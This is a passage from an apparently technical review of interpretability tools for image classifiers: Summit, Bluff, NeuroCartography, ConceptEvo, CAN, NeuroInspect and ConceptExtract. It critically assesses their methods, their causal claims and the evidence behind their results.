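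For comparison, Hohman and colleagues chose the lionfish, which people rarely hold because its spines are venomous. Its graph had no people detectors. This makes the tench result more informative, since people detectors would mean little if they appeared in every graph. The lionfish graph also had oddly few detectors for fish parts. Channels for stripes and quills fed a late channel for an orange fish in water.

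The second scenario began with the map, where some classes, such as "horsecart", moved a long way between layers. In the early layers its neighbours were machines, such as the harvester, the thresher and the snowplough. In the middle layers they were animals, such as the bison, the wild boar and the ox, and in the last layer they were machines again. The graph for "horsecart" contained people, spoked wheels, horses' hips and, later, horses with saddles and harness. Hohman and colleagues suggest that such classes could help test whether the network builds some classes by combining others.

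For the third, they identified the channels shared by the graphs of "black bear" and "brown bear" and looked at where the two graphs diverged. At mixed4c, the bears shared many channels. Closer to the output, each had its own channels for fur and face in its own colour, and a few channels represented bears in general. They concluded that the network appears to separate the two by colour, as a person might, but added that other pairs of classes may not match human expectations so well. Summit displays only one graph at a time, so this comparison went beyond what the interface offered. The paper lists automatic comparison of graphs as future work.

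The fourth scenario exposed a fault in the graphs. Five channels in the first two layers were strongly active whatever the photograph showed. Hohman and colleagues checked this by hand for more than 100 classes and by computer for all of them. One of the channels, channel 67 of mixed3a, responded to the frame of the image. Because the five channels wrongly appeared as important features of many classes, the researchers excluded them and recomputed every graph, leaving the network itself unchanged. Summit cannot automatically detect such channels, so a user who applied it to another network would have to look for them again.

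In the last scenario, Hohman and colleagues proposed an early-exit classifier but did not build it. For classes such as "zebra" and "green mamba", the graph has only a few important channels in the middle layers. They suggested that these channels might be enough to recognise the class, so a network could answer without running its remaining layers. The classifier would take the channels that respond most to each class, from any layer, and feed their maxima into one small final layer. They also note that the pattern may be specific to InceptionV1, whose training used extra outputs partway through the network. These could have pushed the middle layers to form detectors for single classes. Hohman (2020) repeated the idea in the thesis *Interactive Scalable Interfaces for Machine Learning Interpretability*, still as a proposal.

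### From a graph to a cause

The conclusion that InceptionV1 uses people detectors to recognize tench is a claim about cause, but Summit's graph shows only an association. Any network with people detectors will activate them on photographs of people holding fish, whether or not they affect its score for "tench". Summit uses the class only to choose which photographs to count. It never uses the network's score for the class, and its graph stops at mixed5b, before the step that turns channels into scores. TCAV and the labels on the 2019 atlas do use the gradient of the class score.

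The term "attribution graph" has since gained a second meaning that does involve the output. According to *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), attribution graphs in work on language models usually start from the score of one possible next token and trace which features raised it.

The tench reading is still plausible because training adjusts a network's filters to help tell classes apart. If a channel responds to hands holding fish, it probably exists because that combination was useful for some class, and tench is the obvious candidate. But this argument depends on the channel's name being right, and it isn't evidence of how much the channel matters.

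Hohman and colleagues did not test whether switching off a channel or altering a photograph changed the prediction. They could have painted over the hands in the tench photographs and measured how far the score fell, or given the network photographs of hands without a fish. Carter and colleagues ran a test of this kind when they pasted a baseball next to a whale. The bear interpretation could also be tested simply, by recolouring a black bear's fur brown and checking whether the prediction changes.

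The *Summit* paper itself gives evidence that the gap matters in practice. The five channels ranked as important for many classes just because they were always active. Summit counts how often a channel is strongly active for a class but does not subtract how often it is active for all the others, so less extreme cases may remain in the graphs.

The other comes from *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026), which estimated how much each channel raised or lowered the network's top score on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. In the classifier ResNet-50, activations are never negative, but a channel's contribution can be, so a very active channel may lower that score. Melander and colleagues grouped channels that tend to contribute together and, separately, channels that tend to be active together. Then they removed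 the top channels of the group that best matched a class. When they used the groups based on contribution, they had to remove fewer channels to wipe out the network's ability to recognise the class. For "black widow", removing about 2% of the channels greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left the others largely unaffected. The result shows that activation is a poorer guide than contribution to which channels a class depends on, but it doesn't show that any particular Summit graph is wrong, because the study did not test Summit's counts.

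The connections in the graph also need a test. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Žukowska et al., 2026) describes one for vision transformers, a newer type of image network. The test cuts the object that defines the class out of a copy of a photograph and fills the gap with background. The network then runs on this corrupted copy, but the connections in the proposed graph use the activations from the original photograph. If these connections carry the information the network needs, it should give its original answer again.

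Hohman and colleagues acknowledged that researchers had no agreed way to compute attribution. They suggested that Summit could rank channels by relevance scores and keep the rest of its method. Achtibat and colleagues later used scores of this kind for their concept atlas.

### Bluff: the same scores for attacked photographs

Das, Park and colleagues (2020), a team that overlaps with Summit's, adapted the method in *Bluff*, a tool for studying adversarial attacks. Such an attack changes a photograph's pixels, often too slightly for people to notice, so that a network gives a wrong answer chosen by the attacker. Like Summit, Bluff examines InceptionV1. It ranks a channel by the median of its maximum activations over a set of photographs, because the median is less sensitive to extreme values. It also uses the median for connections, because the sets differ in size and plain counts could skew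 the result towards one of them. The graph groups channels by whether they are important for the original class, the target class, both, or only the attacked photographs.

This comparison has an advantage over a Summit graph because the attacked photographs are almost identical to the originals, so the attack must have caused any difference in activation. In one usage scenario, Das and colleagues made the network mistake diamondback snakes for vine snakes. The attack excited channels for blue things, such as blue birds, although vine snakes are green. They also counted the channels that were important only under attack, and found 28 for a weak attack and 9 for a strong one. The counts were 42 and 16 when ambulances were mistaken for street signs, and 29 and 8 when pandas were mistaken for armadillos. They concluded that weaker attacks succeed through many unrelated features.

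The attack excited these channels, but it is still untested whether they caused the wrong predictions, and some may have had no part in them. Das and colleagues planned to let users delete a channel and see how the prediction changes, which would test this directly. The evidence for the pattern also comes from only three pairs of classes and one type of attack.

### Users

The *Summit* paper has no user study. Hohman and colleagues presented the tool to machine-learning researchers in industry and government laboratories, and discussed long-term studies in which these researchers would use it on their own models. The paper doesn't report what the researchers thought of the tool or whether they found anything with it.

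The long-term studies had not taken place by December 2020. Hohman's thesis lists them as future work, and he suggests giving Summit and two other tools to a development team and recording how the team uses them over a long period. Das and colleagues also left user studies of Bluff for later, after what they called positive preliminary feedback. According to Hohman, researchers who build visual tools for machine learning often interview experts beforehand, then demonstrate the tool with example uses instead of evaluating it.

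The thesis does include research with practitioners, but that research was on Gamut, a tool for a much simpler kind of model that adds up one curve per input. Data scientists at Microsoft who tried Gamut were eager to trust its explanations and set aside their usual scepticism about data and models. If people react to Summit in the same way, they may take a channel's presence in a graph as proof that the network relies on it.

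## NeuroCartography: groups of neurons that detect the same thing

A Summit graph shows every channel separately, even when several detect the same thing. In InceptionV1, for example, at least two channels in layer mixed4c respond to dogs' faces, and a Summit user has to spot the similarity by eye. *NeuroCartography* (Park, Das and colleagues, 2021) introduced a tool that finds such groups automatically. The team overlaps with Summit's, and the tool examines the same network and the same 1.2 million photographs. The paper uses "neuron" to mean a whole channel.

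The tool runs in a browser and has a map and a graph. The map shows all the neurons, with neurons for related concepts close together. The graph shows one class at a time, and its nodes are groups of neurons that detect the same concept. Park and colleagues compute the map and the groups in different ways because related concepts may not look alike. For example, a dog's face and tail look different but often appear in the same photograph.

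### Grouping the neurons

The grouping works within one layer and has two stages. The first stage finds the 200 photographs that excite each neuron most, then compares pairs of neurons by the Jaccard similarity of their sets, which is the number of photographs in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If two neurons share 100 photographs, their sets contain 300 distinct photographs, so the similarity is 100/300, or about 0.33.

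The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of neurons, so Park and colleagues estimate the similarity with min-hashing. In effect, the method shuffles all the photographs into a random order and records, for each neuron, the first photograph that belongs to the neuron's set. Two neurons record the same photograph when the first member of their combined sets lies in both, and the probability of that equals their Jaccard similarity, *s*.

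One match says little, so the method uses 6,000 random orders, divided into 2,000 bands of three. Two neurons go into the same group if all three records agree in at least one band. With *r* records per band and *b* bands, the probability is

P = 1 − (1 − *s*ʳ)ᵇ

Here *s*³ is the chance that one band agrees, and (1 − *s*³)²⁰⁰⁰ is the chance that all 2,000 bands fail.

| Similarity *s* | Shared photographs, out of 200 | Chance that one band agrees | Chance of being grouped |
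|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | about 19 | 0.000125 | about 22% |
| 0.1 | about 36 | 0.001 | about 86% |
| 0.2 | about 67 | 0.008 | almost 100% |

Sharing 36 photographs out of 200 is therefore usually enough. Two sets of 200 drawn at random from 1.2 million photographs would share only 0.03 photographs on average.

The second stage separates neurons that detect different things in the same photographs. Most pictures of cars also show a road, for example, so a car neuron and a road neuron may share many of their top photographs. The method samples up to 100 photographs from the group's top sets and marks every position where a neuron's activation is above zero. It then compares the marked positions of two neurons, again using Jaccard similarity and hashing, with 20 bands of 15.

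This test is strict for a single photograph. An overlap of 0.7 gives a 9% chance of a match, 0.8 gives 51% and 0.9 gives 99%. But Park and colleagues group two neurons if they match on even one photograph, which is a much looser rule. A pair that overlapped by 0.7 on all 100 photographs would almost certainly be grouped. Two neurons that detect different things could also be grouped because their patterns happened to cover the same area in one photograph. The test also counts activations just above zero as much as strong ones.

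Park and colleagues chose the band sizes partly by checking how well the example patches in the resulting groups matched, so they had already tuned the groups to look coherent before they asked other people to judge how coherent the groups were.

### The map and the concept cascade

For the map, the tool learns a vector for each neuron from how often neurons respond to the same photographs. It lists the neurons that have a given photograph among their top 200, shuffles the list, and takes neighbouring neurons as pairs. Neurons that share many photographs turn up as a pair more often. For each pair, training tries to reduce the cost

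−log σ(*V*ᵢ · *V*ⱼ)

where *V*ᵢ and *V*ⱼ are the two vectors and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A dot product of 3 gives a σ of 0.95 and a cost of 0.05. A dot product of −3 gives a σ of 0.05 and a cost of about 3. Training therefore turns the two vectors towards each other. On its own, this would pull all the vectors together, so each pair also comes with ten random draws of other neurons from which training pushes it away. UMAP then flattens the vectors into a map.

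The map covers all layers, so a neuron that detects dogs' eyes in an early layer can lie near one that detects dogs' faces in a later layer. When the user clicks a neuron, the tool lists the neurons most closely related to it, with example patches.

The graph adapts Summit's counts to groups of neurons and, like Summit, shows only which groups are active for a class. The concept cascade shows which groups in the following layers a chosen group activates, including groups that matter little for the selected class. When the user clicks a group, the tool sets every value on its neurons' activation maps to 1, without any input image, and computes how the following layers respond. For example, clicking "dog face" in the graph for the Maltese dog also activates "bear face".

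The cascade uses the network's own filters, so it does not depend on which things appear together in photographs. However, no real photograph excites a dog-face neuron equally at every position. Many other neurons would also be active, and some would suppress what the cascade switches on. The cascade shows what a group can excite, but not how much the group contributes to a prediction.

### The crowd experiment

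Park and colleagues tested the groups on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They prepared 99 sets, each with example patches for six neurons. In about 43% of the sets, five neurons came from one of the tool's groups and the sixth was an intruder, drawn at random from the rest of the network. Another 43% were built the same way from groups picked by hand. The other 14% contained six random neurons.

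The workers knew that a set could be entirely random or could contain three to five related neurons. They selected the neurons that belonged together, if any, and described the group in a few words. In all, 244 workers made 3,374 judgements.

| Measure | Baseline | The tool's groups | Hand-picked groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives | 30.6% (random sets) | 11.8% | 6.1% |
| Area under the curve | 0.50 (guessing) | 0.91 | 0.97 |
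| Similarity of workers' labels | 0.30 (labels of different sets) | 0.51 | 0.59 |

A false positive means that a worker included a neuron that did not belong. The second measure, the area under the curve, is the probability that a larger share of workers included a true member of a group than an intruder. It leaves out workers who saw no group in the set, so a group that most people rejected could still score well. The third measure used a language model to compare the meanings of the labels, so "dots" and "round objects" count as similar. This is looser than the one-word test that Ghorbani and colleagues used for ACE.

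The tool's groups came close to the hand-picked ones, although workers wrongly included an intruder about twice as often with the tool's groups. This is good evidence that the groups look coherent. But the workers saw only patches and never opened the tool, followed a cascade or answered a question about the network, so the experiment can't show whether the interface helps anyone understand a model. It also doesn't show that the neurons in a group do the same job, which Park and colleagues suggest testing by removing neurons and tracking the network's accuracy.

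Workers had a false-positive rate of 30.6% on random sets of neurons, even though they knew that some sets had no group. A few of the groups they found may have been real, since two neurons drawn at random can both detect dogs. Still, people who look for a common theme in a handful of patches will often find one. Users of NeuroCartography get less warning than the workers did, because the tool presents every cluster as a group that belongs together.

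### Dog faces, curves and watermarks

The paper's discoveries come from its authors' use of the tool, and one story follows an invented user, Sarah. She opens the dog-face group for the Maltese dog and sees that one neuron lies far from the others on the map. That neuron's nearest neighbours detect furry bodies and furry heads, so she concludes that this region also holds concepts related to dogs.

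In another scenario, Park and colleagues started a cascade from the dog-face group in mixed4c. It led to later neurons for furry dog faces, which matter for the Maltese dog, and to neurons that matter for the beagle and the Appenzeller. They call such a shared route a backbone pathway. They named the concepts themselves and did not switch off the dog-face group to test whether the network would still recognise beagles.

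In the curve scenario, Park and colleagues clicked a known curve detector in mixed3b and followed the cascade to other curve detectors in the network. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, had already found neurons in that layer that each respond to curves of one orientation. They supported this with seven kinds of evidence, including tests on artificial drawings of curves and filter weights written by hand to do the same job. Recovering a known family is a useful check on the tool, though the evidence for the additional detectors is much thinner.

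NeuroCartography's first grouping stage put the family of curve detectors in one group, but the second stage separated them because neurons for different orientations respond at different places.

Later work suggests that the first stage was closer to how the network represents curves. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the network's early layers and found curve features for orientations that no neuron covered. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) used a variant that learns small blocks of directions instead of single directions. One block responded to curves of every orientation, and the activations within it varied with the orientation. They conclude that both the neurons and Gorton's features are fragments of one continuous representation.

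A few neurons lay far from all the others on the map, and their patches showed watermarks. Park and colleagues reason that because a watermark can appear on a picture of anything, watermark neurons would be active together but seldom alongside neurons for any particular content. The nearest neighbours of one watermark neuron in mixed5b were all watermark neurons too.

Research on other ImageNet networks has confirmed part of this. *DORA* (2022) describes an automatic search for outlying units, which also found apparent watermark detectors. The researchers then added watermarks to copies of ordinary photographs and checked that individual units could tell the copies from the originals, which is stronger evidence than a unit's position on a flat map.

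The finding is better supported than the explanation, because watermarks are not spread evenly over the classes. *B-cos Networks* (2022) describes a watermark neuron in a different kind of network. The 500 photographs that activated it most came from only a fraction of the classes, so a watermark is a useful clue to the class. *Mark My Words* (2023) describes a known link between Chinese watermarks and the class "carton". A user who assumed the isolated neurons were irrelevant to the network's answers would probably be wrong.

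### Neurons with several meanings

NeuroCartography can only group whole neurons, but some neurons respond to several unrelated things, such as the InceptionV1 unit for cats and cars. According to *Zoom In*, images optimised to activate this unit show whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets, so it is not responding to a feature that cats and cars share.

Park and colleagues acknowledge that their tool cannot divide a neuron that detects both cats and cars between the two groups. The problem affects every view. If cats fill most of the neuron's top 200 photographs, the user may never learn that it also detects cars. On the map, as in SemanticLens, the neuron tends to land between the cat neurons and the car neurons. A cascade that starts from it would excite later neurons for both. Connections are even harder to read. As *Zoom In* points out, if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with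 five, the single line between them stands for 25 possible connections.

Individual neurons often respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to people, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field. The survey attributes this partly to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several of them.

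SemanticLens has a score that flags these neurons, and *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) offers another, meant for choosing which neurons to study more closely.

Sparse autoencoders can also separate a neuron's different meanings. One neuron in mixed3b responds to curves of two very different orientations. Gorton found that it took part mainly in three features, one for each orientation and one for both. When Gorton forced the autoencoder to use fewer features at a time, the feature for both orientations weakened and the other two grew stronger, which suggests that the mixed feature was a flaw in the autoencoder. These results are examples, and Gorton does not report how many neurons can be split this way.

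### Comparing networks with ConceptEvo and CAN

A developer often wants to know how two networks differ, but NeuroCartography shows only one. *Concept Evolution in Deep Learning Training* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2022) extends its map to several networks. The system, ConceptEvo, first learns vectors for one network's neurons, much as NeuroCartography does. It then gives each photograph a vector, chosen so that the average of the vectors for a neuron's top photographs is close to the neuron's vector. It places neurons from any other network on the same map by averaging the vectors of their top photographs.

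The map can therefore show how a network's concepts change during training. In one example, the team trained the classifier VGG16 with steps that were too large. Its neurons lost most of their concepts before its accuracy reached zero, and in the end almost all the neurons in the last convolutional layer responded to backgrounds. Forty more rounds of training did not bring the concepts back.

The team repeated the crowd experiment with 260 workers. The area under the curve was 0.90 for groups within one network and 0.86 for groups that mixed networks and stages of training. They also ran a test that NeuroCartography lacked. They ranked neurons by how much each one's change during training should help a class, then reset the neurons' activations to those of an earlier stage. Resetting the highest-ranked quarter reduced accuracy more than resetting any other quarter or a random one. This links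 the ranking to the network's predictions, but no one used the map in this experiment.

*CAN* (Li, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) compares two networks by the words that match their neurons. The user chooses one layer from each network. CLIP, a separate network, scores how well each word fits each photograph in a test collection. An existing method, CLIP-Dissect, then measures how closely each neuron's activations follow those scores. A neuron counts as detecting every word for which this measure exceeds a threshold, so a neuron with several meanings can have several words. The words form a tree that runs from "entity" down to individual dog breeds, and bars show the share of each network's neurons that match each word.

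Li and colleagues present four case studies of their own:

- **An early and a late layer of one network.** The early layer matched mainly colours and the later one objects. They included this as a check, because researchers already knew it.
- **Two copies of ResNet-50, one trained on artificial objects and one on natural ones.** Among neurons for underwater scenes, those in the first network matched "snorkel" and "oxygen mask", and those in the second matched sea creatures.
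- **ResNet-50 and a vision transformer.** The transformer used fewer neurons per concept overall, but a comparable share for living things.
- **An ordinary ResNet-50 and one trained to resist adversarial attacks.** On attacked photographs, the ordinary network had no neuron that matched "seat", while the other still had some.

In the second case, the researchers had built the difference in, so the result shows that CAN can reveal a difference that exists. The third result is less certain because Li and colleagues used a threshold of 0.16 from CLIP-Dissect's user study and considered recalibrating it for other networks outside the scope of their work. A threshold that suits one kind of network may be too strict for another, which alone could make the transformer's concepts look sparser. The matched words can also be misleading, as when some dog neurons matched "Tyson", "Leo" and "Bailey",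 probably because CLIP had learned from captioned photographs of pets.

Li and colleagues also interviewed three people at their own institute, one with five years' experience of machine learning on graphs and two who specialised in data visualisation. All three found the interface intuitive, but they disagreed about the tree of words. One of them selected the dog neurons on the map and recognised the region as "animals". The paper does not report that any of them found a difference between two networks.

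### Debugging by neuron with NeuroInspect

*NeuroInspect* (Ju, Park and Lee, 2023) starts from a network's mistakes. For each misclassified photograph, it looks for a small change to the activations of the second-to-last layer that would make the network answer correctly, favouring changes to only a few neurons. The neurons that most often need changing are the suspected causes of the mistakes.

To show what a suspect neuron detects, the method generates a picture that activates both the neuron and a chosen class, using CLIP to keep the picture close to the name of the class. These pictures can separate the different things one neuron detects. For one neuron of ResNet-18, they showed long diagonal lines for bridges, animal faces for sloths and orangutans, and round holes for saltshakers. The user selects the neurons that should not matter for the class, and the method retrains the last layer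 so that the class relies on them about as much as other classes do.

Ju and colleagues tested the pictures by asking people which of three versions was easiest to understand.

| Version | 20 people outside the field | 8 computer-vision practitioners |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary feature visualisation | 17.42% | 3.75% |
| With the class, without CLIP | 39.89% | 16.25% |
| With the class and CLIP | 42.70% | 80.0% |

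These are preferences, and nobody checked whether the people understood the neuron correctly. CLIP makes a picture clearer by adding what it has learned about the class, which may not be something the neuron detects. For the class "cornet, horn, trumpet, trump", it added Donald Trump's face. The method reduces this problem by hiding the parts of a picture that do not excite the neuron.

The tests of the repairs are firmer, because accuracy can be measured. Ju and colleagues trained classifiers on five biased collections of photographs. In one, every dog appeared with a chair. They then tested the classifiers on photographs without the chair or its equivalent in the other collections. Their repair raised accuracy in all five cases, by 2.65 to 23.29 percentage points. Just weakening the neurons' influence on the class lowered accuracy in three of the five.

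They also repaired networks with faults that nobody had planted, and a network trained on Waterbirds. In that dataset, 95% of the water birds appear against water and 95% of the land birds against land.

| Network's task | Weakest part, before and after | Average accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 102 kinds of flower | 33.33% → 58.33% (one class) | 84.66% → 84.26% |
| 101 kinds of food | 43.2% → 58.0% (one class) | 82.65% → 82.20% |
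| Waterbirds | 66.04% → 68.38% (one group) | 91.73% → 91.35% |

The flower network's weakest class was the sweet pea, and one of the suspect neurons responded to a watermark in the sweet pea photographs. The gain on that class may reflect just a few photographs, since some classes in the collection have only 40. The gain on Waterbirds was small. A competing method that used extra example photographs of concepts reached 83.64% on the weakest group.

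Ju and colleagues had looked at pictures for 30 of the Waterbirds network's 2,048 neurons and repaired only six. The network probably also relied on the background through other neurons, as with the melanoma network that Dreyer and colleagues tried to repair. The tool's authors chose the neurons themselves in all these repairs, and the paper notes that success depends on the user recognising a bad neuron.

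## ConceptExtract: concepts defined by the user

ConceptExtract lets users define their own concepts, whereas NeuroInspect's users choose among a network's existing neurons. The user picks out a few examples of a concept, such as shadows, and the tool trains a small detector for it on the network's activations. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2021), from the University of Arizona, Amazon and Bosch, introduced the tool in *Human-in-the-loop Extraction of Interpretable Concepts in Deep Learning Models*.

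ConceptExtract involves the user mainly because the groups found by automatic methods such as ACE may not match any concept a person would recognise. With TCAV, the user has to think of a concept and collect examples of it. ConceptExtract is meant to make both steps easier and to guide the user towards concepts associated with the network's mistakes.

### One round of labelling

Before the user starts, the tool cuts the images into patches. For ImageNet photographs, these are irregular regions of similar pixels. The tool enlarges each region to the size the network expects, fills the empty space with grey, and stores the network's activations for it at one layer. It then uses t-SNE to arrange the patches on a grid with similar ones close together. Each cell holds one patch, so if a patch's cell is taken, it goes in the nearest free one. When the cells run out, the remaining patches stay hidden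 until the user zooms in.

The user can also colour the patches by whether the network classified their source photographs correctly. In one example, this shows a cluster of patches with orange and black stripes, many of them from misclassified photographs. The user marks four or five striped patches as positive examples and the same number of other patches as negative examples, cropping a patch if only part of it shows stripes.

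Ten examples are very few, so the tool makes altered copies by flipping, rotating, shearing, blurring or greying them until it has 200 of each kind. Greying removes colour, so it suits a concept like "stripes" better than "orange and black stripes". The tool then trains a detector with one convolutional layer and one pooling layer, which takes a patch's stored activations and outputs a confidence between 0 and 1. The network under study does not change. One round of training takes about 50 seconds on an ordinary graphics card.

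The tool then scores every patch, and the user corrects the detector. This is a form of active learning, in which a person labels the examples that should teach a model most. People usually choose the examples the model is least sure about, which here would be patches with scores near 0.5. Zhao and colleagues recommend looking for confident mistakes instead, such as a patch without stripes that scores 0.95. The later analysis uses only the highest-scoring patches, so mistakes among those do the most harm.

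After a few rounds, almost every patch scoring above 0.75 shows stripes and no patch scoring below 0.5 does. Judging only by eye, the user decides that the detector is good enough and saves the concept.

### Reading the bars and the matrices

The tool draws a bar chart for each saved concept, showing its TCAV score for every class. Zhao and colleagues describe a bar's length as the concept's importance for the class. But a TCAV score does not measure the size of an effect, so a concept with a tiny effect on every image would get the longest possible bar. Zhao and colleagues also don't mention the repeated runs against random photographs that Kim and colleagues use to rule out chance.

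The other display is a confusion matrix, a table of which classes the network mistakes for which. Each row is a true class, each column is an answer, and each cell holds the share of the row's photographs that got that answer. In this invented example, the network is right about 55% of tiger cats and calls 25% of them tigers:

| True class | Answer: tabby | Answer: tiger cat | Answer: tiger |
|---|---|---|---|
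| Tabby | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Tiger cat | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Tiger | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

ConceptExtract computes one confusion matrix per concept. It takes the 50 patches with the highest confidence and tabulates the network's answers for only the photographs those patches came from. If the diagonal values are lower for "stripes" than for other concepts, the network does worse on photographs with stripes.

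To compare two networks, the tool subtracts one matrix from the other and colours the differences. On the diagonal, blue means the second network is right more often, and red means it is right less often.

Fifty patches come from at most 50 photographs, which is very little data for a matrix. If the striped photographs are spread evenly over three kinds of cat, each row has about 17, and one photograph changes a cell by about 6 percentage points. If they are spread evenly over all ten classes, each row has five, and one photograph changes a cell by 20 points. A user reading the colours of a difference matrix could easily mistake the effect of two or three photographs for a pattern.

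### Ten ImageNet classes

Zhao and colleagues present their two cases as example usage scenarios with an unnamed user. The first covers ResNet-101, an ImageNet classifier, and what they describe as its ten worst classes: tench, barracouta, tabby, tiger cat, tiger, balloon, parachute, castle, church and vault. They sampled 200 photographs from each class.

The TCAV scores showed that the concept "human face" was highly relevant to the class "tench", a fish. Hohman and colleagues had already found people detectors in InceptionV1's graph for this class. The TCAV result is better evidence that faces affect the network's answer, because TCAV uses the network's score for the class and Summit's graphs do not. It also comes from a different network. Both networks learned from the same photographs, in which people often hold the fish, so Zhao and colleagues suggest that the cause is the data and not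 the design of either network.

Training a network on photographs of tench without people would test this explanation. It would be simpler to cover the faces in the existing photographs and measure how much the score for "tench" falls. Zhao and colleagues report neither test.

The scores also showed that the network uses stripes to recognise tabbies, tiger cats and tigers, and the matrix for "stripes" showed that the network often confuses the three. Zhao and colleagues conclude that stripes are the main reason it confuses tigers with tiger cats. The evidence does not fully support this, because most striped photographs in these ten classes show one of the three animals, and the network would probably confuse similar animals whatever feature it used. Some of ImageNet's "tiger cat" photographs show tigers, so wrong labels may also explain part of the confusion.

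### Averaging two networks

The user next compares ResNet-101 with DenseNet, another ImageNet classifier. According to the difference matrices, DenseNet does better on photographs with human faces and worse on photographs with sky. Because the two seem to have complementary strengths, the user guesses that they would work better together. Zhao and colleagues tested this by averaging the two networks' probabilities for each class:

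| Network | Accuracy on the ten classes |
|---|---|
| DenseNet | 80.0% |
| ResNet-101 | 80.5% |
| Average of the two | 81.8% |

These figures fit badly with the description of the classes as ResNet-101's worst, since its accuracy over all 1,000 classes is 77.4%. They may be high because the sample includes photographs that the network was trained on, which networks classify more accurately. It must include some, since it has 200 photographs per class and ImageNet's validation set has only 50. If the accuracies come from this sample of 2,000, the gain over ResNet-101 is about 26 more photographs classified correctly.

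Averaging the two networks' predictions would probably have helped even without the tool. Suppose a photograph shows a tiger cat. One network gives "tiger" 0.55 and "tiger cat" 0.45, and the other gives 0.10 and 0.90. The averages are 0.325 and 0.675, so the combined answer is right. This works for any two networks that make different mistakes, as long as the one that is right tends to be more confident.

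Researchers had known for years that averaging the predictions of several networks could reduce error. According to *Deep CNN ensembles and suggestive annotations for infant brain MRI segmentation* (2017), averaging five networks cut the top-five error on the 2012 ImageNet benchmark from 18.2% to 16.4%. Top-five error is the share of photographs whose true class is not among the five most likely predictions.

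*No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) paired ResNet-50 with many other networks, including a DenseNet, without looking for complementary concepts. The gain from averaging rose with the share of photographs that exactly one of the two networks got right. When the networks differed in architecture, as ResNet-101 and DenseNet do, each was more confident on the photographs that only it got right, but these photographs did not belong to particular classes. The study looked at classes and not at concepts such as sky, so it does not rule out the pattern that the ConceptExtract user saw. However, its results mean that a gain of 1.3 points is no evidence for that pattern. A larger gain for ResNet-101 and DenseNet than for pairs whose matrices show no complementary strengths would be better evidence.

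### Shadows on the road

The second case concerns a safety problem for self-driving cars, which must notice small things on the road, such as a pallet or a ball that has fallen from a lorry. Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues (2016) published the data for this task, *Lost and Found*, with 112 video sequences, 2,104 annotated frames and 37 types of obstacle. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of road-safety datasets, still treats it as one of two benchmarks for the task.

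Zhao and colleagues trained a network they call DenseNet-FCN to label every pixel of a frame as obstacle, road or other. Here the tool used rectangular patches of three sizes, to keep the surroundings in view. The frames yielded more than 4 million patches. Zhao and colleagues sampled 2,533, of which about 1,000 contained an obstacle.

The user colours each patch to show which pixels the network labelled correctly and notices that the network sometimes misses an obstacle in the shadow of a tree. To find out whether this happens across the dataset, the user defines the concept "shadow" and trains a detector in the same way as for stripes. The confusion matrix shows that the network does worse on images with shadows than on images with other concepts. The TCAV scores indicate that shadow influences all three labels.

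Neither display shows whether shadows cause the network to miss obstacles, since shadow might affect all three labels without being the reason for those errors. The matrix may also be misleading because the user found the concept by looking at patches with errors. If the positive examples came from those patches, the detector may have learned to find patches that resemble the network's failures, whether or not they contain a shadow. The dataset has labels for types of obstacle but none for shadows, so Zhao and colleagues could not measure how often the detector was right.

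They then tested the idea by changing the training data. They drew a random line across the box around each obstacle, darkened one side, and blurred the edge to look more like a real shadow. Then they trained the network further on these images. They repeated the test on DeepLabV3+, a stronger network for the same task.

They report intersection over union (IoU). For one label, this is the number of pixels that both the network and the human annotators gave that label, divided by the number that at least one of them gave it. If the network and the annotators each marked 100 pixels as obstacle, and 70 of those pixels were the same, the IoU would be 70/130, or about 54%. NeuroCartography uses the same ratio, under the name Jaccard similarity, to compare sets of photographs.

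| Network | Obstacle | Road | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-FCN, no added shadows | 50.6 | 75.8 | 95.4 |
| DenseNet-FCN, added shadows | 53.1 | 83.6 | 96.8 |
| DeepLabV3+, no added shadows | 57.4 | 82.8 | 96.8 |
| DeepLabV3+, added shadows | 58.6 | 82.8 | 96.8 |

Obstacle IoU rose by 2.5 percentage points in one network and 1.2 in the other. Few tools of this kind have led to a measured improvement in a network. Subramonyam and Hullman found that over 60% of the papers they surveyed gave no concrete evidence that the tool had affected the model or its training.

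However, Zhao and colleagues compared the added shadows only with no augmentation. They did not test unrelated changes, such as blurring the obstacles, shifting their colours or darkening random parts of the road. Varying the training images often makes a network more accurate, however they are varied, so the gain may have little to do with shadows. The paper also describes the improved network as "fine-tuned", which suggests it had extra training that the original did not.

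The figures for the road make this more likely. In DenseNet-FCN, road IoU rose by 7.8 points, three times the gain on obstacles, although the artificial shadows fell only inside the boxes around obstacles. Those boxes contain a little road, but hardly enough to explain the gain. The network may not have finished learning. DeepLabV3+ started out better, gained less on obstacles and did not change on the road.

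Zhao and colleagues also give standard deviations only for the networks with added shadows, not for the original ones. For obstacles, these are 0.5 and 0.3 points, well below the gains. The most direct check of the explanation would have been to compare the IoU on frames with real shadows before and after, because most of the gain should be there if the explanation is right.

It is also unclear how much the tool contributed to the idea. Pinggera and colleagues had listed strong changes in illumination among the dataset's challenges five years earlier, and Zhao and colleagues name lighting as a possible cause of errors in their introduction. An engineer could have tried artificial shadows without ConceptExtract. The tool adds a quick way to collect similar failures and see how common they are.

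The later paper *Visual Concept Programming* (Hoque, He and colleagues, 2022) uses visual concepts to label images in bulk, with the aim of improving the data instead of the model. Its team shares one member with ConceptExtract's, Liu Ren of Bosch.

### Tests of the labelling

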